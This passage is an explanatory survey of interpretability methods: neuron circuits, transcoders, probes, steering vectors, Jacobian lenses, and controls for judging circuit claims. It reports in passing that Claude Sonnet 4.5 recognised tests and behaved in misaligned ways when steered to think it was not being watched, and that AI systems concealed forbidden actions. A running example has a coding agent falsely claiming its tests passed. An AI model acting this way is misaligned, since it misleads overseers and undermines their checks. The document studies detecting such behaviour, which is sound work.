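2. They make the model linear for that prompt. As in a local replacement model, attention weights and normalisation keep their recorded values. Llama's nonlinear function is x · σ(x), where σ(x) lies between 0 and 1, so they also hold σ(x) at its recorded value.
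3. One backward pass shows how strongly the answer depends on each neuron. Multiplying this by the neuron's value gives its score. If there is a contrasting prompt, they multiply by the difference between the neuron's values on the two prompts instead.
4. They keep the highest-scoring neurons and compute the edges between them in a similar way, blocking routes through other MLPs.
5. They test the circuit in the original model, with all other neurons set to their average values.

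RelP also has a rule to prevent double counting. Each neuron in Llama multiplies two numbers, one of which acts as a gate. If the numbers are 3 and 2, the neuron's value is 6, but multiplying each number by its gradient credits 6 to both, for a total of 12. RelP halves both credits so that they sum to 6.

Arora and colleagues tested the method on subject–verb agreement, for example whether Llama continues "The parents" with "are" or "is". Their main measure is

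faithfulness = (circuit alone − nothing) / (whole model − nothing)

where each term is the difference between the logits of the two verbs, and "nothing" means that every neuron has its average value. If the whole model favours "are" by 4, the circuit alone favours it by 3.8 and "nothing" gives 0, the faithfulness is 0.95. They also do the reverse, averaging out the circuit while keeping everything else. A good circuit then leaves almost no preference for either verb. They call this second measure completeness, but it is unrelated to the completeness score of an attribution graph.

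Using neurons instead of MLP outputs made the circuits about a hundred times smaller. With an older attribution method that needed ten backward passes, neurons still did somewhat worse than autoencoder features. With RelP, which needed only one pass, neurons did as well as the features, and about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both measures. The comparison didn't penalise the autoencoders for their errors, since their circuits could include the error term as a node. Neurons also did well when scored without contrasting sentences, which is important because real behaviours seldom come with neatly paired sentences.

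This is a narrow test, though, because the neurons outside the circuit keep their average values, which supply whatever the sentences have in common. The 200 neurons account for the choice between two verb forms, but probably not for the whole prediction. The circuit was also far less compact when measured in edges, taking about 100,000 of them to reach a faithfulness above 80%.

In a second experiment, closer to the intended use of an attribution graph, Arora and colleagues asked the chat version of Llama for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found 257 neurons with high scores. They picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups much like those in Haiku's graph, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the strength of a group changed the answer in the expected way for every group except "state". Changing the strength of a single "say a capital"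 neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions.

That is good evidence that single neurons can have recognisable roles in an 8-billion-parameter model. But the readable circuit covers less than a tenth of the high-scoring neurons, and some of the labels fit loosely. One of the "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one "say Austin" neuron responds to words ending in "un". Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. *ADAG* tries to solve this problem by clustering the neurons. Neuron circuits also treat attention as fixed, so, like transcoder graphs, they don't show how attention patterns are computed.

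### Neurons in a 35-billion-parameter model

The largest published test so far comes from the interpretability company Goodfire. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an Alibaba model with 35 billion parameters. It is a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which layers contain many small MLPs, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them.

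The researchers first removed the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on every run, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. They then traced how earlier neurons drive each neuron and how later ones use its output, and sorted each neuron's activity into *modes* that do different jobs. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. One exception was a neuron for Colorado that also had a rare mode for tornadoes.

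Finally, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote a short description of each. A judge model used these descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time. Replacing a neuron's strong activations with values simulated from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. The descriptions also made it possible to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

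The 95% comes from an easy test, in which the judge had to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text. Random text rarely mentions Colorado, so even a vague description such as "western US states" would probably do well, though it would do worse if the alternatives were passages about Utah. The 73% is stronger evidence because it depends on predicting the value at each token, but it applies only where the neuron is strongly active.

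In the companion essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata goes further. He estimates from preliminary audits that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative firing separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He says the figures depend on how many weak activations are included and what counts as one job. By contrast, the typical neuron in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability in 2023.

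Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and modern model designs. He also thinks many seemingly arbitrary neurons have expanded from one function to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A reader who saw only the first and last stages would call it polysemantic. Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis, and part of the disagreement about superposition is now about how readily related functions should count as one.

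### Why Anthropic's comparison favoured transcoders

Ameisen and colleagues had already compared transcoders with neurons in 2025, and the transcoders came out ahead. They used only neurons whose activation exceeded a threshold. Some cutoff is necessary to keep a neuron graph readable. But the choice of cutoff matters, and the three studies also asked different questions:

| | Ameisen and colleagues | Arora and colleagues | Tigges and colleagues |
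|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons kept | strongly active ones | those that most affect the answer | strongly active ones |
| Compared with | transcoders | autoencoders | the unaltered model |
| Main question | Which units suit a replacement model better? | How few units control one choice? | How much activity does the model need, and can people describe it? |

An activation threshold can discard the neurons that matter. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 10 and adds 0.01 to the answer's logit per unit of activation, while another has an activation of 1 and adds 0.8 per unit. Their contributions are 0.1 and 0.8. A threshold of 5 keeps only the first, whereas RelP would rank the second higher. Arora and colleagues complain that nobody at Anthropic reported the obvious alternative of running the same tracing algorithm on neurons instead of CLT features. A fairer cutoff might have narrowed or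 closed the gap.

Tigges and colleagues also sorted neurons by strength and got good results, but they measured the loss, which gives little evidence of whether a graph would be readable. A model can work well with a tenth of its neurons and still have far too many for anyone to follow. If a model's active experts had 100,000 neurons in total, keeping 7.8% would still leave 7,800 per token, compared with 235 active features in Haiku's largest CLT.

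These results are compatible, because neurons may be enough to explain one choice on one prompt, while transcoders may still produce a more compact graph of everything behind an output. Settling this question would require a direct comparison that uses the same prompts, attribution method and number of nodes, and tests the results by intervening on the underlying model. Shabalin and Piotrowski's comparison on Gemma 3 comes closest, and it found that filtered neurons matched the model's outputs better.

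Model design may also matter. Arora and colleagues suggest that gated MLPs and experts make neurons sparser, so neurons may be easier to use in new models than in the older ones that gave them a poor reputation. The designs of the leading commercial models are secret, so it is unknown how far this applies to them. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous writer testingthewaters (2026) raises this point about Goodfire's work but expects at least some of that work to carry over.

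### Two laboratories change their priorities

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it no longer aimed for complete reverse-engineering. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) say they now pick a concrete safety problem, try the simplest methods first, and measure progress by whether these work. Several of them also produced the Gemma Scope 2 transcoders, so the team didn't stop building such tools altogether.

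Their own experience with sparse autoencoders was a large part of the reason. They spent much of 2024 lowering reconstruction error without finding out what a lower error was good for. When they turned to practical tasks, the results were mixed. For example, they had expected classifiers built on autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Nanda writes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that autoencoders were good at suggesting unexpected explanations, but simpler methods beat them at detecting or changing a concept that the researcher could already name.

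Nanda and colleagues' first example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests but had become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's internal activity on two prompts, one suggesting a test and one a real user, and subtracted the difference while the model ran. The model then showed misaligned behaviour about 8% of the time. Autoencoder features did no better than this simple subtraction.

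Nanda and colleagues also think that most existing techniques struggle with the behaviours that matter now, which involve large models, long reasoning and agents acting in complicated settings. They see no sign that the approximation error of learned features will go away. This fits Zhuo and colleagues' results, in which the error of CLTs fell slowly as they added features. Nanda and colleagues still describe ambitious reverse-engineering as one bet among several.

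A year later, on 3 December 2026, Anthropic's team described a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team's main aim used to be to understand models fully by decomposing them into readable parts. The team now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to studying models at other levels of abstraction. Lindsey had worked on the decomposition approach as lead author of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

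One reason Lindsey gives is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, which makes it harder to catch trouble by reading what they write. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without written reasoning. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and people need to know why.

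The people who made these decisions know the tools well, and their choices are evidence about which methods produce useful results soon, but weaker evidence about whether attribution graphs are accurate. DeepMind's negative results in particular came from using autoencoders to detect and change known concepts, which isn't the purpose of a replacement model.

### Probes, steering vectors and lenses

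The simpler tools all work on the residual stream vector h at some layer and don't try to reconstruct how the model computed it. A *linear probe* is a classifier that computes

score = w · h + b

To build a probe for the coding agent, the company would collect true and false test reports, record h for each, and fit w and b so that false reports get high scores. This takes labelled examples and very little computation. The probe might learn something that merely accompanies false reports, such as long error logs, so the company should test it on new kinds of tasks.

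A *steering vector* changes behaviour instead of detecting it. In the case of Sonnet 4.5, it was the difference

v = h("you're in a test") − h("you are talking to a real user")

and the model ran with h − αv in place of h, where α sets the strength. One pair of prompts can be enough. The main danger is side effects, because v may also contain other differences between the two prompts.

Both tools require someone to name the concept first. The *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, can show concepts nobody asked about. For each layer, the software computes how later activity responds to small changes in h, and averages the resulting matrices over a large number of token positions. Multiplying h by this average matrix J̄ gives a vector that it can translate into vocabulary words:

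h  →  J̄ h  →  words that the model is disposed to use

On the Dallas prompt, a good lens should show "Texas" somewhere in the middle layers, which would reveal an intermediate step that doesn't appear in the output. It wouldn't show what led the model to "Texas", or whether the model used it to reach "Austin".

Some token positions produce very noisy matrices, which spoil the average. In October 2026, Anthropic reported an improved version, the J++ lens, which sorts a layer's activity into clusters, computes a matrix for each, and learns how much weight each should get. The learned weights mostly discard the clusters that give poor readings. The J++ lens also calculates the matrices with a variant of the method behind RelP, and filters out words that appear for no good reason. In Anthropic's tests, it found intermediate steps more reliably than the original lens.

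A lens is also small, because it has only one matrix per layer. For a model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192, square matrices would hold about 5.4 billion numbers, compared with about 10 trillion in the hypothetical CLT. Once the matrices have been computed, applying the lens to a new prompt takes hardly more compute than running the model.

Other tools, such as activation oracles and natural language autoencoders, describe a model's internal activity in sentences. These descriptions are easier to read than any other method's output, though they may also be the hardest to trust. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critique of DeepMind's approach, objects that nobody can trace which part of the activity led to a description, and that the model writing it can make things up.

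### The case for continuing with replacement models

None of these simpler tools shows a sequence of steps. A probe could show the company that its agent represents the claim "the tests passed" as false, but not how the agent came to make it. The agent might have copied a phrase from its instructions or worked out that a failure would be unwelcome. A graph might distinguish between these. The trend that worries Lindsey makes this more valuable, because steps that a model no longer writes down have to take place inside it. But errors often hide part of the graph when a problem takes many internal steps.

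Replacement models can also reveal causes that nobody has thought of. For example, the researchers who found that Haiku plans its rhymes would have had no reason to build a probe for planned rhymes beforehand. Once they saw signs of planning in the graph, they could have tested for it with a simpler tool. On this view, a replacement model is worth training, despite the compute required, for the hypotheses it produces, even if people check most of them by other means.

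A broader argument concerns how science advances. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* pointed out that Newton and Darwin could hardly have said beforehand what their theories would be useful for. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* adds that if interpretability always has to beat simpler methods on a metric, the work that survives will be whatever wins, whether or not it produces understanding. Others in the discussion replied that nearly all progress comes from modest steps. The argument is a reason for some people to keep working on full decomposition, but it doesn't establish whether the parts should be transcoder features or neurons. Cammarata wants the same kind of understanding without a learned replacement.

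The best technical reason to prefer transcoders is that they produce compact circuits. One feature in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can stand for a long chain of near-copies across layers, whereas a neuron circuit has to include every link. However, spanning layers in this way also lets a CLT skip steps that the model really takes. Better automatic labelling would make compactness less important, since a graph with thousands of nodes is easier to use if software can sort them reliably. Training is also less of an obstacle when trained transcoders are already available, as with the open per-layer transcoders for Gemma 3.

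### Which method for which question

Anyone who can use a model only through its developer's interface is limited to the methods in the first row of this table. The other methods require access to the model's internal activations.

| Question | Method to try first | Main cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| What in the prompt sets off the behaviour? | Edited prompts and the model's written reasoning | Running the model many times | The written reasoning may leave out the real cause |
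| Is a concept I can name present? | Linear probe | Labelled examples | It detects something that only accompanies the concept |
| Can I weaken or strengthen that concept? | Steering vector | One or more pairs of prompts | Side effects |
| What is the model considering but not writing? | Jacobian lens | One matrix per layer, computed once | The model may not use what the lens shows |
| What might explain a behaviour that puzzles everyone? | Autoencoder features, if someone has released them | Reading feature labels | Missing or overly narrow features |
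| Which parts of the model decided between two answers? | Neuron circuit | One backward pass to score neurons, more for edges, then labelling | Hundreds of neurons to sort, and fixed attention |
| By what steps did the model reach this answer? | Attribution graph with ready-made transcoders | About two hours of expert reading per prompt | Errors, skipped steps and fixed attention |

For the coding agent, the company would start by changing the prompt, perhaps telling the model that failed tests are acceptable. If the false reports stopped, the company would have a likely cause and a fix the same day. It could then use a probe to monitor for any remaining false reports. If the reports continued and nobody knew why, a lens or a set of autoencoder features could suggest what the model was representing when it wrote them.

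It would make sense to trace a circuit only after that. The releases listed earlier include no open transcoders for a 70-billion-parameter model, so the company would start with neurons, at the token where the model produces "passed" rather than "failed". It wouldn't have to label all the model's neurons first. In the Dallas example, Llama had more than 450,000 neurons at each token position, but only 257 nodes scored high enough to need an explanation. If the company could reproduce the behaviour in Gemma 3 27B, it could use the existing transcoders there and treat the result as a hypothesis about its own model.

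Training a CLT makes sense mainly for a group that will study one model many times. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, the 550,000 hours would cost $1.1 million, which is $1,100 per question for a thousand questions and $110,000 per question for ten. The group also needs time to read the graphs. If only a quarter of them are satisfying, as Lindsey and colleagues estimated for Haiku, and each takes two hours to read, then each useful graph takes about eight hours of expert work. Per-layer transcoders are cheaper to start with, because the group can train them one layer at a time and stop if the first few are no more readable than the neurons.

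## Judging what a finding on a limited model shows

Most published circuits come from models far smaller than the ones people use every day, or from replacements that miss a good part of the model they stand in for. What a reader can conclude from such a circuit depends on which of four claims the researchers are making:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Prompt claim: the mechanism acts on this prompt | Changing its features in the underlying model has the predicted knock-on effects, and changing random features doesn't |
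| Task claim: it explains a task in this model | The same effects on many new prompts. The circuit alone does most of the work, and the model fails without it |
| Size claim: it changes with size in a known way | Evidence for the task claim at three or more sizes of one model family, with comparable replacements |
| Large-model claim: it holds in large, general-purpose models | Interventions in several such models, on ordinary text as well as test sentences |

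The claims differ in how far they extend a finding and, separately, in how strong their evidence is. Shi and colleagues grade the strength of evidence on a six-level scale. At the lowest level, a decoder can read a feature from the model's activity. At the fifth, changing the feature changes the model's behaviour through the proposed pathway. At the highest, the explanation predicts the results of interventions that weren't used to build it. Even evidence at the highest level can come from a single prompt, in which case it doesn't show whether the explanation holds for other prompts.

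Someone who traces the same circuit in several large models can make a claim about large models without knowing how the circuit changes with scale. Most researchers can't do that, so they extrapolate from smaller models. The Qwen3 studies of planning and memory stop at 14 billion parameters, so applying their findings to the largest models requires extrapolating a long way.

### How each kind of limit matters

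A small underlying model limits only the size claim and the large-model claim. A replacement that fails to reproduce much of its underlying model weakens the prompt and task claims, however large that model is. Interventions partly avoid this problem because their effects appear in the underlying model itself. Haiku's CLT failed to reproduce 21.7% of the MLP output, yet swapping its Texas features for California ones still made Haiku answer "Sacramento". A poor replacement can therefore lead to a well-tested discovery, but it can't support a claim that the circuit is complete or that the model lacks some step.

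Researchers can easily confuse the two limits when they compare model sizes, so the memory study on Qwen3 measured top-token agreement at each size.

### The greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small

In 2023, Michael Hanna and two colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", where the next number should be from 38 to 99. GPT-2 represents "37" as a single token, so it has to make the whole comparison before it produces the next token. The researchers found neurons that make years after the start year more likely and years before it less likely. Many of the important neurons were in the MLP of layer 10.

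Dunefsky and colleagues returned to the task with per-layer transcoders. They began with one prompt and traced the strongest paths to the answer:

```
"37"  →  number features in layer 0  →  attention head 1 of layer 9
      →  features in layer 10  →  raise years after 37
```

This result matches the earlier account, which came from a different method. On its own, it supports only the claim about the prompt, and fairly weakly, because attribution traces a path through the replacement model but doesn't show what happens in GPT-2 when someone blocks that path.

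To move towards the claim about the task, they wrote all 100 prompts with first years from 1700 to 1799 and picked the layer-10 features whose activation varied most. The layer-0 features most strongly connected to these through the attention head were those for two-digit numbers. This was also true when they calculated the connections from the weights alone. Only 100 of GPT-2's more than 50,000 tokens are two-digit numbers, so the result could easily have been different.

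Finally, they set all but the top k features of layer 10 to zero and measured performance as k grew, then did the same with neurons. A handful of features recovered most of the original performance, and it took many more neurons to match them. But adding the 24th feature sharply reduced performance. That feature raised all the years about equally, so it didn't help separate right answers from wrong ones. The transcoder did better again without it, but the researchers only knew to remove it after seeing the results.

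The task claim therefore has decent support for one layer. The test left the rest of GPT-2 intact, so it doesn't show that the traced path explains the whole task. The size claim has no support, because Dunefsky and colleagues traced circuits only in GPT-2 small, though they trained transcoders for models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

Even the definition of the task may not carry over to larger models. Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen models split numbers into single digits, so they would complete the year in two steps, and the second digit would matter only if the first is a 3. A large model will certainly complete the sentence correctly, but that doesn't show that it uses this circuit.

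### The same task through a cross-layer transcoder

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* studies the same task in the same model, but uses a CLT. The CLT has about 590,000 features, an L0 of 79 and a token accuracy of 59%. Goodfire drew an attribution graph for one prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", and took the 16 features with the largest effect on each of the ten most likely answers. It then ran about 100 prompts with other years to see what these features did.

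Some of the features behave differently from the neurons of the original study:

| | Neurons | Per-layer transcoder | CLT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts used to choose units | many | 100 | one |
| What typical units do | raise years after the first year, lower those before it | respond to a range of first years and raise the years that follow | some raise large numbers whatever the first year is; others respond to only a few first years |

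One of the strongest CLT features mostly promotes years above 60, almost regardless of the first year, so it can wrongly promote 62 after 1790. Another has an effect only when the first year is 1711. A third favours small numbers, the opposite of what the task needs. A fourth promotes even numbers after an odd one, and in ordinary text it responds most strongly just before the second half of a contrast, as in "pros and cons".

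The choice of prompt probably explains part of the difference. After 1711, 88 of the 100 possible endings are correct, compared with 62 after 1737. A feature that favours numbers above 15 is almost enough to complete this prompt correctly, so a graph of it is unlikely to contain a real comparison. Goodfire suggests that combining several prompts might give a cleaner circuit.

The features for very few years are harder to explain away. They look like entries in a lookup table, which a CLT can learn in place of a multi-step calculation, but GPT-2 could also contain such special cases. Suppressing what the 1711 feature writes would help decide. If the feature corresponds to something in GPT-2, this should damage the answer after 1711 but not the answer after 1712. Goodfire's evidence comes from attribution, which can't distinguish between the two possibilities.

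The accounts agree that information about the first year travels to the last position and that late layers turn it into a preference for some years over others. They disagree on the units along that route, so readers can trust the route more than any description of a single feature.

### Controls that keep a finding from being empty

A result is weak evidence for a mechanism if it would also appear without it. The most basic control is to apply the method to an untrained network.

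Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, studied sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They copied each model and replaced the copy's trained weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread. They then trained autoencoders on both versions and automatically scored the interpretability of both sets of features.

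In many settings, features from the random networks scored about as well as features from the trained ones. Scores fell to near chance in another control, which replaced the vector of every incoming token with fresh noise. Heap and colleagues also found that the gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models than in the larger ones, so the score became less informative as the models grew.

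A likely reason is that a random network still passes on which token it received. An autoencoder can then learn a feature for the word "Tuesday", and "the word Tuesday" is an easy explanation to write and to check. To detect this, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens, using entropy:

H = −Σ p_t log₂ p_t

Here p_t is the share of the feature's activation that falls on token t. A feature for a single word has an entropy of 0, and one spread evenly over eight words has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose from early to late layers in trained models, as one would expect if later features are more abstract, but stayed low in random models.

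Other scores do differ between trained and random networks. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 study of a transformer trained on chess games, in which the researchers tried to reconstruct the board from autoencoder features. The score was 0.85 for the trained network and 0.01 for a random one. But surface cues can inflate this score. At the first layer, where other tests found little information about the board, it was still 0.52. It fell to 0.01 when the researchers ignored pieces on their starting squares, which are easy to guess.

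Human labels need a control as well. In a 2021 experiment on the language model BERT, people read the sentences that most strongly activated a direction and looked for a pattern. They found one in 80% of cases for the model's own units and 82% for random directions, but only 14% for random sets of sentences. So a convincing label is weak evidence that the model uses the labeled feature.

These experiments concern autoencoders and neurons. Shi and colleagues found no comparable independent audit of CLTs or attribution graphs. They propose comparing a trained transcoder with a random one that reconstructs the MLP equally well, treating attention and errors the same way for both. If the trained transcoder predicted the effects of new interventions no better than the random one, its learned features would contribute little to its graphs. The perturbation tests on the 18-layer model included random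 vectors, but they varied the perturbation, not the transcoder.

Simple baselines can also expose a weak measure. The greater-than studies score a model by the total probability it gives to later years minus the total it gives to all other years. A program that ignored the prompt and always answered "99" would score 1 on 99 of the 100 prompts and −1 on the last, for an average of 0.98, which is higher than GPT-2's score. The connections from specific years to specific features make such a trivial explanation unlikely, but the score alone can't rule it out. A stricter measure would compare the years just after the starting year in the prompt with those just before it.

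Researchers can also guard against finding what they expect. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) define understanding a network partly as being able to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs. Dunefsky and colleagues applied a similar standard to their method in *blind case studies*. They picked a random feature in GPT-2 and tried to work out what it responds to from the circuit alone, without reading any text that activates the feature.

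In one case, the paths into a feature led back to features for semicolons, for years such as 1973, for surnames and for an opening bracket. The researchers guessed that the feature responds to semicolons between academic citations. They then looked at the texts it responds to, which included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". This is good evidence because the guess was specific and could have been wrong. A count of right and wrong guesses over a large random sample would make the evidence stronger.

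Finally, the prompts that test a circuit should differ from those that led to it. The memory study on Qwen3 held out 30% of its graphs for this purpose. Dunefsky and colleagues used the same 100 greater-than prompts both to choose features and to score them. Since these cover every possible ending, a new test would have to change something else, such as the century or the sentence. It could also include prompts that need an *earlier* year, such as "The architect who finished the bridge in 1737 was born in 17". If the same features promote later years just as strongly there, the circuit favors later years whether or not the sentence calls for them, which is a cruder behavior than "greater-than" suggests.

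### When a circuit explains a fifth of the behaviour

A paper can report a good score for one circuit and then interpret a smaller one. Shi and colleagues give an example from work by Marks and colleagues on Pythia-70M. For subject–verb agreement, about 100 autoencoder features accounted for most of the behaviour, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. But the circuits that the researchers described were smaller than this and had a faithfulness of 0.21.

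As in the work on Llama's neurons, this means the circuit alone reproduced about a fifth of the model's preference for the right verb. The rest depends on features outside the described circuit and on error nodes. Removing the error nodes in the residual stream severely disrupted the model. The other 79% is not necessarily a separate mechanism, because features interact and adding a few missing ones could raise the score a great deal.

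A partial account like this can still be useful if someone can check the result directly. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise people's professions from text, using data in which gender predicted the profession perfectly. They then identified 67 features behind the classifier's decisions. A person read the features' descriptions and removed 55 that seemed irrelevant to the profession.

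On balanced data, the classifier's accuracy on its worst group rose from 24.4% to 76.0%. Removing the same number of random features left it at 24.4%. The same procedure on Gemma 2 2B raised worst-group accuracy from 18.2% to 50.0%. Accuracy showed whether the edit had worked, so nobody needed a full explanation of the classifier.

A partial account can also show that a mechanism exists and contributes something, but it can't show that a mechanism is absent. Suppose a company wants to confirm that its coding agent's decision did not depend on whether anyone was watching. If the account leaves four-fifths unexplained, that dependence could be in the unexplained part.

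### Models made simple on purpose

Some researchers choose a limited model because they can then explain a larger share of it. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers at OpenAI on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at first and fewer as training went on, down to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes it hard for the model to spread a concept over many neurons.

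The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. For every task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task well when everything outside it was replaced with its average value. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in standard, or *dense*, models with the same loss on ordinary code. Removing only a circuit's nodes badly damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

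In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections:

```
opening quote  →  "is a quote" neuron     →  sets where the attention head attends
               →  "which quote" neuron    →  sets what the head copies  →  matching quote
```

The second neuron is positive for a double quote and negative for a single quote. Unlike an attribution graph, this circuit includes the reason for the attention pattern and covers all the prompts in the task. In a forum post of the same title, lead author leogao (2025) calls the circuits "global rather than datapoint dependent", so they are evidence for the task claim as well as the prompt claim.

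Another circuit led to a prediction about new inputs. To decide whether to close one list or two nested ones, a model averaged a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. If this account is right, a longer list should dilute the average and cause the model to miss the nesting. Gao and colleagues found that longer lists did cause this error, and that dense models of similar ability made it too.

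This is a promising way to learn about larger models from small ones, because anyone can test a prediction about behaviour without building a replacement model. A successful prediction wouldn't prove that the models share a circuit, since other mechanisms might also weaken as the input gets longer. But a model that closes brackets correctly in long files can't be relying on this average alone.

Sparser weights make a model less capable. With the total number of parameters held fixed, they gave smaller circuits but a higher loss. Wider models improved the trade-off, but Gao and colleagues couldn't keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. They call sparse models extremely inefficient to train and run, and consider them unlikely ever to match the abilities of the leading models. They interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple,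 and each took about a day. A year later, Barez and colleagues still describe the same size limit, and a 70-billion-parameter model has roughly a thousand times as many parameters.

To reach models that people already use, Gao and colleagues propose *bridges*. They train a sparse model next to an existing dense one, with a bridge before every attention and MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder that translates the dense model's activity into the sparse model's, and a decoder that translates it back. Training asks for two things:

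- The translations should be accurate in both directions.
- If a run starts in one model and crosses a bridge into the other, the output should still match that of the dense model.

A researcher could then change one readable unit in the sparse model and make the corresponding change in the dense one. The results so far are preliminary. A bridged sparse model is also a replacement model, though one that covers attention. As with other replacement models, it may match the dense model's activity without computing its outputs through the same steps.

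Later work has focused more on studying small models in depth than on moving to large ones. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of individual nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers have an interpretable role, a far larger share than in dense models such as Pythia-70M.

Models built this way can also serve as a test with a known answer. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina trained a five-layer model on children's stories in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP can be active at once. The MLP output is then a sum of eight known vectors, which is the kind of structure that transcoders are meant to recover. They trained a transcoder and an autoencoder on one layer, giving each the right number of features and the right sparsity:

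| | Transcoder | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 1% | 3.8% |
| Average cosine similarity between each true output vector and its closest match | 0.709 | 0.465 |

The transcoder did clearly better, which supports using transcoders for circuits. But a cosine similarity of 0.709 means an angle of about 45 degrees. The transcoder reproduced 99% of the layer's output but didn't recover many of the true units accurately. There is little reason to expect a closer match in a large language model, where nobody knows the right number of features and the error is at least twenty times higher.

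Korznikov and colleagues also measured how much wider a model must be to make up for sparser activity. Over 35 small models, the loss roughly followed

loss ≈ 1.70 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015)

where M is the width of the MLP relative to the residual stream and K the number of active neurons. Going from 64 active neurons to 8 therefore takes an MLP about 2.3 times as wide. That is a modest price, and it suggests that sparse activity might be easier to scale than sparse weights. All 35 models had five layers and learned from the same simple stories, however, so this is a reason to try larger models and not a forecast of what they will do.

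### When a negative result is informative

If a researcher looks for a mechanism and doesn't find it, the model may lack the mechanism, the replacement model may have missed it, or the search may have been too narrow. To conclude that the model lacks it, the researcher has to show that the other two explanations are unlikely.

How much a failed search shows depends on how often the method succeeds when the mechanism is there. Suppose a mechanism has a 50% chance of being present, and a method finds it on half the prompts where it operates and never reports it falsely. One failed search lowers the probability that the mechanism is present only from 1/2 to 1/3. Ten independent failures lower it to about 1 in 1,000. But failures are rarely independent. If the transcoder never learned the relevant feature, the method will miss the mechanism on every prompt, so searching more prompts adds no evidence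 that the mechanism is absent.

A *positive control*, meaning a known mechanism that the same transcoder should reveal in the same model, helps show whether the transcoder can find what is there. Another useful check is whether the model represents the information at all. In the chess study, simple probes had trouble reading 6 of 15 strategic concepts from the network, and the autoencoders also did worst on these. This is most likely because the network represented those concepts poorly, rather than because the autoencoders failed.

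The absence of a mechanism in a small model is weak evidence that a large one lacks it. Qwen3 showed planning at 14 billion parameters, even under a definition with two strict conditions, but the small Qwen3 models showed almost no planning. However, one model that clearly lacks a mechanism is enough to refute a claim that *every* language model uses it for a given task.

A method's failures on a limited model generalize to larger models better than its successes do. If a CLT replaces a two-step calculation with a lookup table in a five-neuron network, we need further evidence before trusting a larger CLT to avoid this. But a method that works on a tiny model may work only because the model is tiny.

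When a prediction fails, Sharkey and colleagues point out that researchers may have to improve either their description of the parts or the way they divided the model into parts. In the greater-than circuit, a wrong prediction about the 1711 feature could mean that researchers mislabelled it, or that GPT-2 has no such unit.

### A checklist

These questions apply to reading a paper about a limited model, and to planning one:

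1. Which of the four claims does the evidence support, and does the abstract make a stronger one?
2. How large is the underlying model, and how much did the replacement miss on the prompts in question?
3. Did the researchers intervene in the underlying model, and did the test include effects that could have failed to appear?
4. How well do random features, an untrained network and the simplest constant answer score on the same measure?
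5. Which prompts led to the circuit, and which ones tested it?
6. What did the researchers predict before the experiment, including the layer and strength of the intervention?
7. How much of the behaviour does the circuit they describe account for, as opposed to a larger one that they only scored?
8. If they found nothing, could the model do the task, and did the method find a known mechanism in the same model?
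9. If they extend the finding to larger models, what result in a larger model would prove them wrong?
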